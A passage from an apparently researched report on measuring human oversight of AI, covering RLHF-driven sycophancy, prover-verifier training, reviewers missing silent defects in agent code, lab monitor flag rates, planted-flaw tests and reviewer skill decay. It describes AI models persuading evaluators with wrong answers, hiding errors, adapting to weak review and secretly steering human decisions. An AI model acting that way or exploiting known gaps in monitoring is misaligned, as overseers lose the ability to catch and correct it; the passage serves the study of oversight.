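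*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition for when such a reward model causes harm. To a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's false belief if the reward model scores responses that endorse the belief higher, on average, than those that don't. A developer could check this on the original model's responses before starting RLHF, which would give an earlier warning than any test of people. But the check covers only agreement with users, and wrong outputs can be persuasive in other ways.

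The effect of the time limits is harder to judge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators were already wrong on more than 40% of the questions before RLHF. More time would probably have helped them find fabricated quotations, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or compare experts with non-experts. Their result applies best to reviewers who can check only part of what they approve.

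### Training for legibility and against flattery

Rewarding correctness alone can make outputs harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who were asked to judge each solution within 45 seconds. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

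This seems to conflict with the better results that Wen and colleagues got from rewarding correctness. The likely explanation is that rewarding correctness removes the incentive to be persuasive but doesn't give the model a reason to stay readable. How much readability suffers may depend on the task and the length of training.

Kirchner and colleagues counteracted the loss by training the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model alternated between producing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. The verifier then trained on both kinds, and the process repeated.

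By the end of training, people judged the model's helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged solutions from before the training, and the model solved more problems than it had at the start. It solved about 60%, compared with 80% for the version trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). In a smaller pilot study, people got worse with each round at judging the deliberately wrong solutions, so the method may also teach a model to hide errors better when instructed to.

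Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define legibility by whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning. For oversight, the share of bad answers that evaluators catch matters most.

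Training against flattery has also had mixed results. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with labels describing how strict its evaluator is, then tests it with a strict label. The model's average agreement with false statements fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. But the model learned to respond strongly to the label in only six of nine training runs, and it stayed sycophantic in the other three. The experiment did not measure human error.

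The best evidence so far that training can make a model's errors easier for people to judge comes from school mathematics, where every answer is known.

### Repeating the test with each new model

An organisation could turn this kind of experiment into an indicator by keeping a comparable panel of evaluators and a set of tasks with known answers, then repeating the test before each new model is released. The panel's catch rate and false-alarm rate would show whether the new model's errors were harder to recognise. Testing during training could reveal this even earlier. Kirchner and colleagues compared solutions from two stages of the same training run, and said they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training so that solutions stayed legible. One way could be to stop when the catch rate falls below a minimum acceptable level.

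Detecting a fall like the one in programming, from 70.4% to 52.1%, takes about 110 wrong outputs from each model, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the organisation must generate about 2,200 outputs to collect that many. The known answers identify the wrong ones, so the panel can judge just those and a similar number of correct outputs. The panel should see the same proportion of wrong outputs in every round, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

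Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an old model is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 6% of all outputs are wrong and accepted. If a new model is wrong only 5% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, that figure falls to 3%. Users are better off on average, but the human check is weaker, which matters if the remaining errors are more dangerous or the model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar work.

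### What else changes between models

A stronger model's errors may be harder to catch even without approval training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the checkers rejected far fewer of the wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. People might not show the same pattern, but comparing a panel's accuracy on two generations of models can't show whether approval training or greater ability caused a fall. To separate the two causes, developers have to test evaluators on the same model before and after RLHF, as Wen and colleagues did. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the earlier version.

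Comparing the models only on problems that both got wrong keeps the problems equally difficult, but it becomes impractical as models improve. If one model is wrong on 10% of 250 problems and its successor on 5%, at most 12 problems qualify.

The evaluators may also change during a study. In their pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed ten people solutions from successive stages of training, in order, over a month. They later suspected that practice or fatigue had affected the results. In the main study, they mixed solutions from different stages, limited each person to four hours and did not tell evaluators whether their judgements were correct.

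A panel that is used repeatedly should judge outputs from the old and new models in the same sessions, without being told which model produced each one. Suppose the panel caught 70% of the old model's errors last year, and this year it catches 75% of the old model's errors and 60% of the new model's. Comparing this year's 60% with last year's 70% gives a drop of 10 points, but the difference within this year's sessions is 15 points because the panel has improved since last year.

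The task set has to be large so that nobody judges the same problem twice. It should also stay private, or developers may train new models on it. Recruitment must stay consistent, because a panel's score can change when selection becomes stricter or looser. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their first 45 recruits, particularly people who agreed with the model blindly. A panel chosen this way will probably catch more errors than ordinary reviewers do. New models may also write longer answers, which would lower the catch rate under a fixed time limit. Testing some outputs with a longer limit would show how much of the drop is due to lack of time.

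The hardest problem is that the panel can be scored only on tasks with known answers. On those tasks, developers can reward correctness directly and depend least on human approval. They have to rely more on approval where the right answer is hard to establish, as with long-term advice or a judgement that a plan is safe. A panel's catch rate could therefore hold steady on programming problems while evaluators become easier to mislead on the tasks where their approval shapes the model most.

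## People reviewing the work of AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a single answer. Someone who supervises an AI agent instead receives a finished piece of work, such as a changed program, often with a report that its tests have passed. They have to decide which parts to check and when to stop checking.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors in an AI agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment described the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent defect", meaning it passed the checks but violated one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the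 code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

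Participants readily noticed the code that failed the checks, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In four other cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The share they fixed ranged from 1 in 12 on a task about overlapping class times to 9 in 12 on the refund task. The study reports no false-alarm rate for correct code, so its results can't separate differences in people's ability to detect defects from differences in their readiness to suspect a fault.

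### Did people who seemed vigilant catch more?

In 37 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they had checked the agent's work more than the task required.

| How the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
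| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

A log that recorded only whether someone had tested the code would therefore have made most of the failures look like careful reviews. The best sign of a good review was a test that could expose the defect. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases in which they ran such a test. But an organisation can recognise such a test only if it already knows the defect, so it can use this measure on planted errors but not on ordinary work.

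People's confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had detected the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who always rated themselves as thorough were not necessarily more thorough than people who gave lower ratings. An organisation that surveys its reviewers should therefore look for changes in each person's ratings instead of ranking reviewers by them.

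Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold in larger studies, organisations should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

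People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that people find more errors when they review for longer. The average times for each task suggest that they don't. The refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while people spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task and nearly all of them failed.

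Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not fix one. They may have been reading or thinking, but a keyboard log would look the same if they were looking at a phone. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. In the pooled data, people paused their gaze on fewer points per minute during successful reviews (147, compared with 167 in unsuccessful ones). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other paused on about seven more points per minute when they succeeded. The pooled result therefore probably reflected differences between people rather than between successful and unsuccessful reviews. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones either.

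### What made people check more carefully

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had passed a fuller evaluation. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks could reveal the defect, and they interpreted the results better. Their average confidence hardly changed.

Practice and suspicion may each explain part of this improvement. One participant who had failed a task thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Reviewers at work seldom find out so quickly what they missed, so the experiment may overstate what they would catch, especially since the agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks. On the other hand, another participant admitted trying less hard because nothing important depended on the result.

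An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If the effect is real, people will catch planted errors more easily just after the agent has visibly failed, so a fair test would have to vary when the errors appear.

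### Signals from ordinary work

Planting errors takes effort, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest also watching for signs of poor reviewing in data that organisations can collect during normal work. They do not test these signs in their paper, and each can have a cause other than poor reviewing.

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer is skimming | The reviewer knows the code better, or the agent is making smaller changes |
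| Reviews of complex work take no longer than others | The reviewer gives everything the same quick look | New automatic tests cover the complex parts |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | The reviewer has stopped resisting | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| The reviewer asks for less evidence when the stakes are high | The reviewer has stopped investigating | The agent now supplies the evidence without being asked |
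| The agent's reports become more confident and easier to skim as the reviewer tires | The agent is adapting to weak review | People leave simpler tasks for the end of the day |

The approval rate is especially hard to interpret, because it depends on the agent as well as on the reviewer:

share rejected = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate

Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time, and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer then rejects 18% of all outputs. If a better model cuts the agent's error rate to 5% and the reviewer works equally well, the rejection rate falls to about 8%. It would also fall to about 8% if the agent had not improved and the reviewer's catch rate had dropped from 70% to 21%.

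*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the rejection rate with a separate measurement of the AI's error rate. That would distinguish the two explanations in this example. It still wouldn't show whether the reviewer rejects the right outputs, since a reviewer who rejected 5% of outputs at random would match a 5% error rate but catch only one error in 20.

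Ghanem also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. This is a reasonable rule over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen, which may contain no errors.

Careless reviewers can also produce reassuring signals. Asking an agent to check its own code would count as a request for evidence, but people who did nothing more specific usually missed the silent defects. Once reviewers know that their employer measures review time, they can leave a page open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger and also warn that employers could use the data for surveillance or to judge performance.

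Employers may also want reviews to be shorter. Anthropic reports that its Claude models spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. A manager trying to reduce that delay could see falling review times as an improvement.

These signals are still worth collecting because they can prompt a test. If a reviewer's times fall by half, the organisation can plant errors in the work that reviewer checks and see whether the catch rate has fallen too, without having to guess why the times changed. It is unknown whether the signals would change early enough to give warning. Dissanayake and colleagues measured behaviour and detection in the same session, so their data can't show whether behaviour changes before detection declines.

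### How much agent activity people see

Developers of leading AI models use large numbers of agents to write code and run experiments. Anthropic had about 30,000 working at any one time in August 2026. People can't review everything these agents do, so other AI models, called monitors, read the records of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, collects what the companies had disclosed about human review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. Anthropic has said that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read about one in every one to two million transcripts.

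Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the work records of OpenAI's coding agents were escalated for human review. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity and none set off the most severe alert. The range follows because 1,000 is 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system, so people reviewed an even smaller share of ordinary work.

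The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figure counts cases above a certain severity, while Anthropic's counts what people read after AI systems have filtered the flags, and only on its most-used internal platform. Both figures cover dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who look over an agent's code before using it.

### Coverage and competence

These figures measure coverage, which is how much of the agents' work people look at, but not competence, which is whether people recognise a problem when they see one. Low coverage may be acceptable if the monitors select the right cases, and a company could double its coverage by asking reviewers to read twice as fast, which could make them miss more problems.

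For a problem to reach a person and be recognised, three things have to happen:

share caught by reviewers = share flagged × share of those passed to a person × share of those recognised

Suppose that monitors flag 90% of serious problems, the filter passes half of these to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 70% of the problems they receive. Reviewers then catch about 32% of all serious problems. If the monitors improve to flag 99% and the filter passes on 70%, but reviewers recognise only 50%, the overall share caught rises to about 35%. A company that measured only the overall share would see a small improvement and miss a serious decline in its reviewers' performance.

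The companies have published more about their monitors than about their reviewers. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. Apollo Research has tested monitoring systems at both companies by planting failures in real records of agents' work.

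In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that no company had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic had said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries or its human review. OpenAI had listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A test at Anthropic would have to separate summarizing from reviewing, because a competent reviewer can miss a problem that the summary leaves out. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to read either the summary or the full transcript of a faulty case. If only those who read the summary missed the problem, the company would need to improve its summaries rather than its reviewers.

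### Looking back at reviewed work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company tracks what happens to a random sample of its agents' work. The sample could include code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record every known defect, how serious it was, and whether it was found during the review, at another point before the work went into use, or afterwards.

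These records give a rough catch rate. If reviewers find 60 defects and another 20 emerge later, they caught 75% of the known defects. But if 40 more remain undiscovered, the true catch rate is 50%. AI errors may be especially likely to stay hidden, because companies designed many of their checks to catch human mistakes.

Recent work will also look better than older work, because its defects have had less time to emerge. A company could correct for this by counting only the defects found within, say, three months of each review. To estimate how many defects nobody has found, it could have a second team examine a random sample much more thoroughly.

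Comparing closely reviewed work with lightly reviewed work can be misleading too. People usually examine risky work more closely, and close examination finds more defects, so the most closely reviewed work may appear to be the worst. Randomly selecting some items for closer review would avoid this problem.

Some of the failures recorded in a retrospective can still serve as warnings. If a defect gets past a reviewer but someone finds it before the code goes into use, the company learns about the weakness before it causes harm. Chan and colleagues consider retrospectives the most demanding of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, partly because people and agents often write different parts of the same work. People can also disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis.

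### Planting flaws for reviewers to find

Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test, similar to adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of airport luggage. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security weakness, and report the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers missed.

This would test the whole system under realistic conditions but reveal little about the reviewers. If the monitors or the filter stopped most of the planted flaws from reaching a person, the company would have too few cases to estimate the reviewers' catch rate. It should therefore also plant flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers did 50 reviews a week and one in ten contained a planted flaw, the company would collect only five test cases a week, so a precise estimate would take months.

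The planted flaws also have to resemble the agents' own. Ghanem describes a ratio that could check this:

ρ = share missed of the agent's own flaws ÷ share missed of flaws planted independently

If reviewers miss 30% of the planted flaws but 60% of the agent's own, the ratio ρ is 2, and the planted flaws make the reviewers look much better than they are. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the test is fair. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes, since a new model may make different mistakes. But a company can count only the agent's flaws that somebody eventually found. The hardest ones to notice are missing from the calculation, so the true ratio may be higher.

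Ghanem also predicts that people will share more of the machine's blind spots if they see its verdict before forming their own, and that, when there is a lot of work, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than approving every action. Neither prediction has been tested with this ratio, but a company that already planted flaws could test both by randomly assigning reviewers to different procedures.

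### Time to review and fix

Finding a problem is of little use if people act too late, so Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the review had begun, so hiring more people to read alerts would hardly have shortened it.

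The average delay in detecting problems can be misleading because it leaves out problems that nobody has found yet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, describes such a case. By the company's own account, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the relevant transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, Anthropic's average would not have included the incident. When a company finds an old problem, it should correct the averages it has already reported.

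Pistillo and colleagues argue that a sudden increase in the time to review and fix could warn governments that an incident is overwhelming a company's staff. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, clearing them would take about two years. Staff could probably work faster in an emergency. But Anthropic might respond to a surge by filtering flags more strictly, since its reviewers already read only about one in 2,000. The time per review would then stay the same while the number of unread flags grew, so companies should report both.

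Reviews can also become faster because people have stopped reading carefully. A company that reports a shorter delay should therefore report the reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm rate for the same period.

### Approving an agent's proposals

People at these companies still make the most important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. As agents prepare more of the options, the people choosing between them may come to accept whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

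One proposed test is to plant flawed proposals and measure how many of them reviewers reject. A company should also include sound proposals, to measure false alarms, and would need a safe way to withdraw any flawed proposal that someone approved. Because a company makes few major decisions in a year, it would have to collect most of its cases in exercises, which managers might recognise as tests.

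## Calculating how much unaided skill an organization must keep

The tests described so far estimate how well evaluators perform, but not how well they need to. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, calculate the level needed when an organisation relies on an automated checker to find errors and the checker stops working. Until the organisation can repair it, train more people or bring in help, its own reviewers have to find the errors.

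The calculation covers one specified type of error at a time. It matters only if the work has to continue during the outage. An organisation that can safely pause, or that has a second checker, may need little or no unaided skill.

### Why squared sensitivities add

Suppose a reviewer and a checker each give every output a suspicion score, and each has a d′ of 1, meaning that their scores average one standard deviation higher for faulty outputs than for correct ones. Adding the two scores doubles the gap between the averages to 2. If the random errors in the scores are independent, they partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only to √2. The combined d′ is 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41, and its square is 2, the sum of the two original squares. The squares also add for sources of unequal quality if each score is weighted in proportion to its source's d′.

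Gan and Gan use this rule to split an organisation's ability to detect an error into three parts:

total d′² = baseline + trained skill + checker

The baseline is the d′² of people without specialist training, who can still run simple tests or notice something obvious. Trained skill is the d′² that practice and training add to this baseline. The checker contributes its own d′², which falls to zero if the checker fails completely.

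Detection tests can measure the untrained baseline, trained skill and the checker's contribution. The paper's middle example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, and they wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs in both cases. Their d′ is therefore 2.993 with the checker and 1.645 without it. Squaring these gives 8.96 and 2.71, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Untrained people have a d′ of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Subtracting this baseline from the unaided 2.71 leaves 2.46 for trained skill.

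### From a detection target to a skill requirement

An organisation first chooses the catch rate it needs during an outage and the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. To catch 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, its reviewers need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.926. Squaring that gives 8.56, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 gives the skill they need, 8.31. The organisation in the example has 2.46, so it needs about 3.4 times as much skill. That may not take 3.4 times as much training, and the organisation would have to measure how much skill its training produces to find out.

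Tolerating more false alarms lowers the requirement considerably.

| Errors to catch without the checker | Skill needed at 5% false alarms | Skill needed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

An organisation could therefore plan to be more cautious during an outage. This would cause more delay and rework, because reviewers would reject four times as many good outputs.

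The strictest target in the table may suit people who audit an AI system for deliberate sabotage, because one missed attempt could do serious damage. Gan and Gan point out that an organization with such a strict target would have to rely more on pausing the work or using a second checker for protection.

### Skill lost while new training takes effect

Reviewers who only just meet the requirement when an outage begins may soon fall below it. Suppose that they lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training started at the beginning of the outage first helps four periods later. A team that starts with exactly the required skill has 90% of it one period later, then 81%, then 72.9%. To stay above the requirement until the new training counts, the team must start with more:

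starting skill = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the survival rate, the share of skill that remains after each period, and L is the training lag, the number of periods before new training takes effect. With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the team needs 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the requirement.

For the 90% target, that means starting with a skill of about 11.4 instead of 8.31. Reviewers who started at 11.4 would catch about 96% of errors on the first day. Those who started at 8.31 would catch 90% on the first day but only about 81% by the fourth period. An organisation that wants to catch 90% of errors throughout the outage therefore needs a higher pass mark on the tests it runs beforehand.

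The result depends heavily on the estimates of skill loss and training time. If reviewers lose 20% of their skill each period instead of 10%, the team must start with 1.95 times the requirement. If they lose 10% but training takes eight periods, it must start with 2.09 times the requirement.

An organization needs a smaller reserve if people are already in training. If those finishing their training add 10% of the required skill in each period, they replace the 10% that the team loses, so the team can start with only the required skill. The reserve can also be smaller if checking work by hand during the outage restores skill quickly. But training that starts only after the checker fails can't help with decisions people make before it takes effect.

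### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Maintaining skill costs money, partly because people work more slowly without AI. Gan and Gan show that improving the checker can lead an organisation to spend less on skill, even if its managers foresee the consequences and bear the full cost of every error.

In the middle example, one extra unit of skill would raise the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 61% without a checker, but only from 91.1% to about 93.5% with the checker working. If the organisation replaced the checker with one whose d′ is 4, the extra unit would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. A better checker leaves skill just as valuable during an outage but makes it worth much less on ordinary days, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it.

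Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each one chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows each organisation after its checker has worked without interruption for a long time, and then what happens when the checker fails.

| Checker | Checker's own d′ | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
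|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.5 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.5 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 4.0 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These failure rates are simulated, not observed. They depend on the assumptions that the checker is out of action 20% of the time, its outages last about eight periods on average, and people lose 15% of their skill each period. The recovery after the first period is also optimistic, because the simulated training starts to help in the next period. With a lag of four periods, the organisation with the strongest checker would stay near its low point for longer.

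Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses the smallest share of errors of the three. It misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, although it misses more during outages (41.3%, compared with 23.0%). This comparison assumes that errors are equally common at all times, which might not hold, since a single software update could both disable the checker and introduce new faults. An attacker able to choose the moment would wait for the start of an outage after a long quiet period, when the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5% of errors.

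A minimum standard protects against badly timed outages better than minimising average cost does. Requiring each organisation to be able to catch at least 50% of errors at the start of any outage would add nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. The organisation would also not need to estimate how often outages happen, which its own records may be too short to show.

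The incentive to let skill decline is stronger when other people suffer most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails.

In this model, a better checker always reduces the incentive to maintain human skill if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates, even faulty outputs may seldom look suspicious enough to reject. A better checker can then make human skill more valuable by bringing more faulty outputs close to the rejection threshold, but only when people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. A checker that catches at least half of them with only the baseline evidence still reduces the incentive.

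The result also holds only if reviewers' skill helps to find errors while the checker is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that values skill as a backup for when the AI fails. In that model, the firm needs the backup less often if the AI becomes more reliable, but not if it only becomes more capable. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers catch errors that a working checker misses. If they don't, fewer outages would give it a new reason to cut their training, but a more capable checker alone would not.

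The fall in unaided detection among the Polish endoscopists is consistent with Gan and Gan's prediction that better checkers cause larger falls, but a study of one type of software can't test that prediction.

### Do people and checkers combine their evidence this well?

The additive rule describes the best possible use of two independent sources, and people often fall well short of it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An automated aid with a d′ of 3 provided a verdict that was right 93% of the time. People working alone had a d′ of about 2, so the rule predicts a d′ of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, with the aid. They reached only about 2.6, which is lower than the d′ of the aid alone.

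The aid raised people's d′² by about 2.6, although its own d′² was 9. Telling people how strong the aid's evidence was didn't help, and neither did awarding points for correct answers.

A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" gives people less information than one that reports a score, so the best possible d′ is slightly lower. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation that subtracts 0.3 times the product of the two d′ values from the sum of their squares. For a person with a d′ of 2 and a checker with a d′ of 3, that lowers the best possible d′ from 3.6 to about 3.3, which explains only a small part of the shortfall.

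*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a later experiment with 127 people, found that people fell furthest below the best possible result when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They fell short because they relied too little on good aids, the opposite of the automation bias found in many of the medical studies. If reviewers behave like this at work, the simulated catch rate of 99.3% with the strongest checker is probably too high.

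Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker alone and the reviewers both with and without it. In the middle example, the reviewers and the checker should reach a combined d′² of 8.96. If they reached only 6.25, the checker's own score, the reviewers would be adding nothing. The shortfall shows how much detection the organisation is losing, but not whether this is because reviewers defer too much, ignore good advice, or make the same mistakes as the checker.

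Shared mistakes can account for a large shortfall even if people use the checker perfectly. If the random errors in the reviewers' and the checker's judgements were correlated at 0.5, the combined d′² in the middle example would be about 6.5, so the reviewers would again add almost nothing.

Such overlap is likely, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for machines too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, in mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

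Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals check for this overlap before adopting an AI tool. Doctors and the AI diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

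Proving that errors are independent takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and an AI with independent errors would pass with enough certainty in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

Mistakes that reviewers share with the checker affect the skill requirement less than they affect the prediction about better checkers. When the checker is not working at all, reviewers need a d′ of 2.926 to meet the 90% target, whatever mistakes they used to share with it. If the checker still partly works, shared mistakes matter again, and an organisation that subtracts the checker's remaining d′² from the requirement will keep too little skill.

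### How soon would a test reveal lost skill?

In the middle example, where d′ is 1.645, a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct outputs estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that interval corresponds to catching between 31% and 69% of errors.

This is precise enough to show that the organisation is far below the 2.926 it needs for the 90% target, but it is much less useful near the target. To be 95% confident that reviewers can catch 90% of errors, an organisation using a test of this size would need to see them catch about 96%, with 5% false alarms.

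The test is too imprecise to detect skill loss from one period to the next. A 15% loss from a d′² of 2.46 is 0.37, less than half the standard error of about 0.8. Each of two tests would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 correct outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss.

Waiting longer makes the loss easier to detect, but more errors get through in the meantime. Suppose the reviewers in the middle example stop practising and training. Two tests with 400 faulty and 400 correct outputs each would have an 80% chance of detecting the decline after about five periods, when the unaided catch rate would have dropped from 50% to 31%. With 100 of each, reaching the same chance would take about 16 periods, and the reviewers would then be catching about 16% of errors, little better than the 13% that untrained people catch.

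Pooling results across many reviewers reduces the standard error of d′, and so does adding correct outputs, which are usually easier to find than faulty ones. At a low false-alarm rate, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct outputs, so using 400 of them with 100 faulty ones reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16.

Records of practice could give an earlier warning, because in the model an organisation that gets a better checker cuts practice first, and skill declines over the following periods. To tell whether a cut is dangerous, the organisation has to know how much its practice contributes to skill. Gan and Gan suggest estimating this from repeated unaided tests, by relating each score to the previous score and to the practice and training in between. The same analysis gives the survival rate.

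Luck can distort the estimate of how fast skill fades. People who score unusually well on one test tend to score lower on the next even if they have lost no skill, so a simple analysis overestimates the rate of fading. To correct for this, the organisation can split each test in half and use the score on one half to remove the effect of luck on the other. It can estimate the training lag from how long past trainees took to become competent.

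The checker also needs regular tests on current work. If the work gradually changes, the checker can miss more errors without anyone noticing, and the outage will in effect have started before the organisation knows about it.

### A study of working teams

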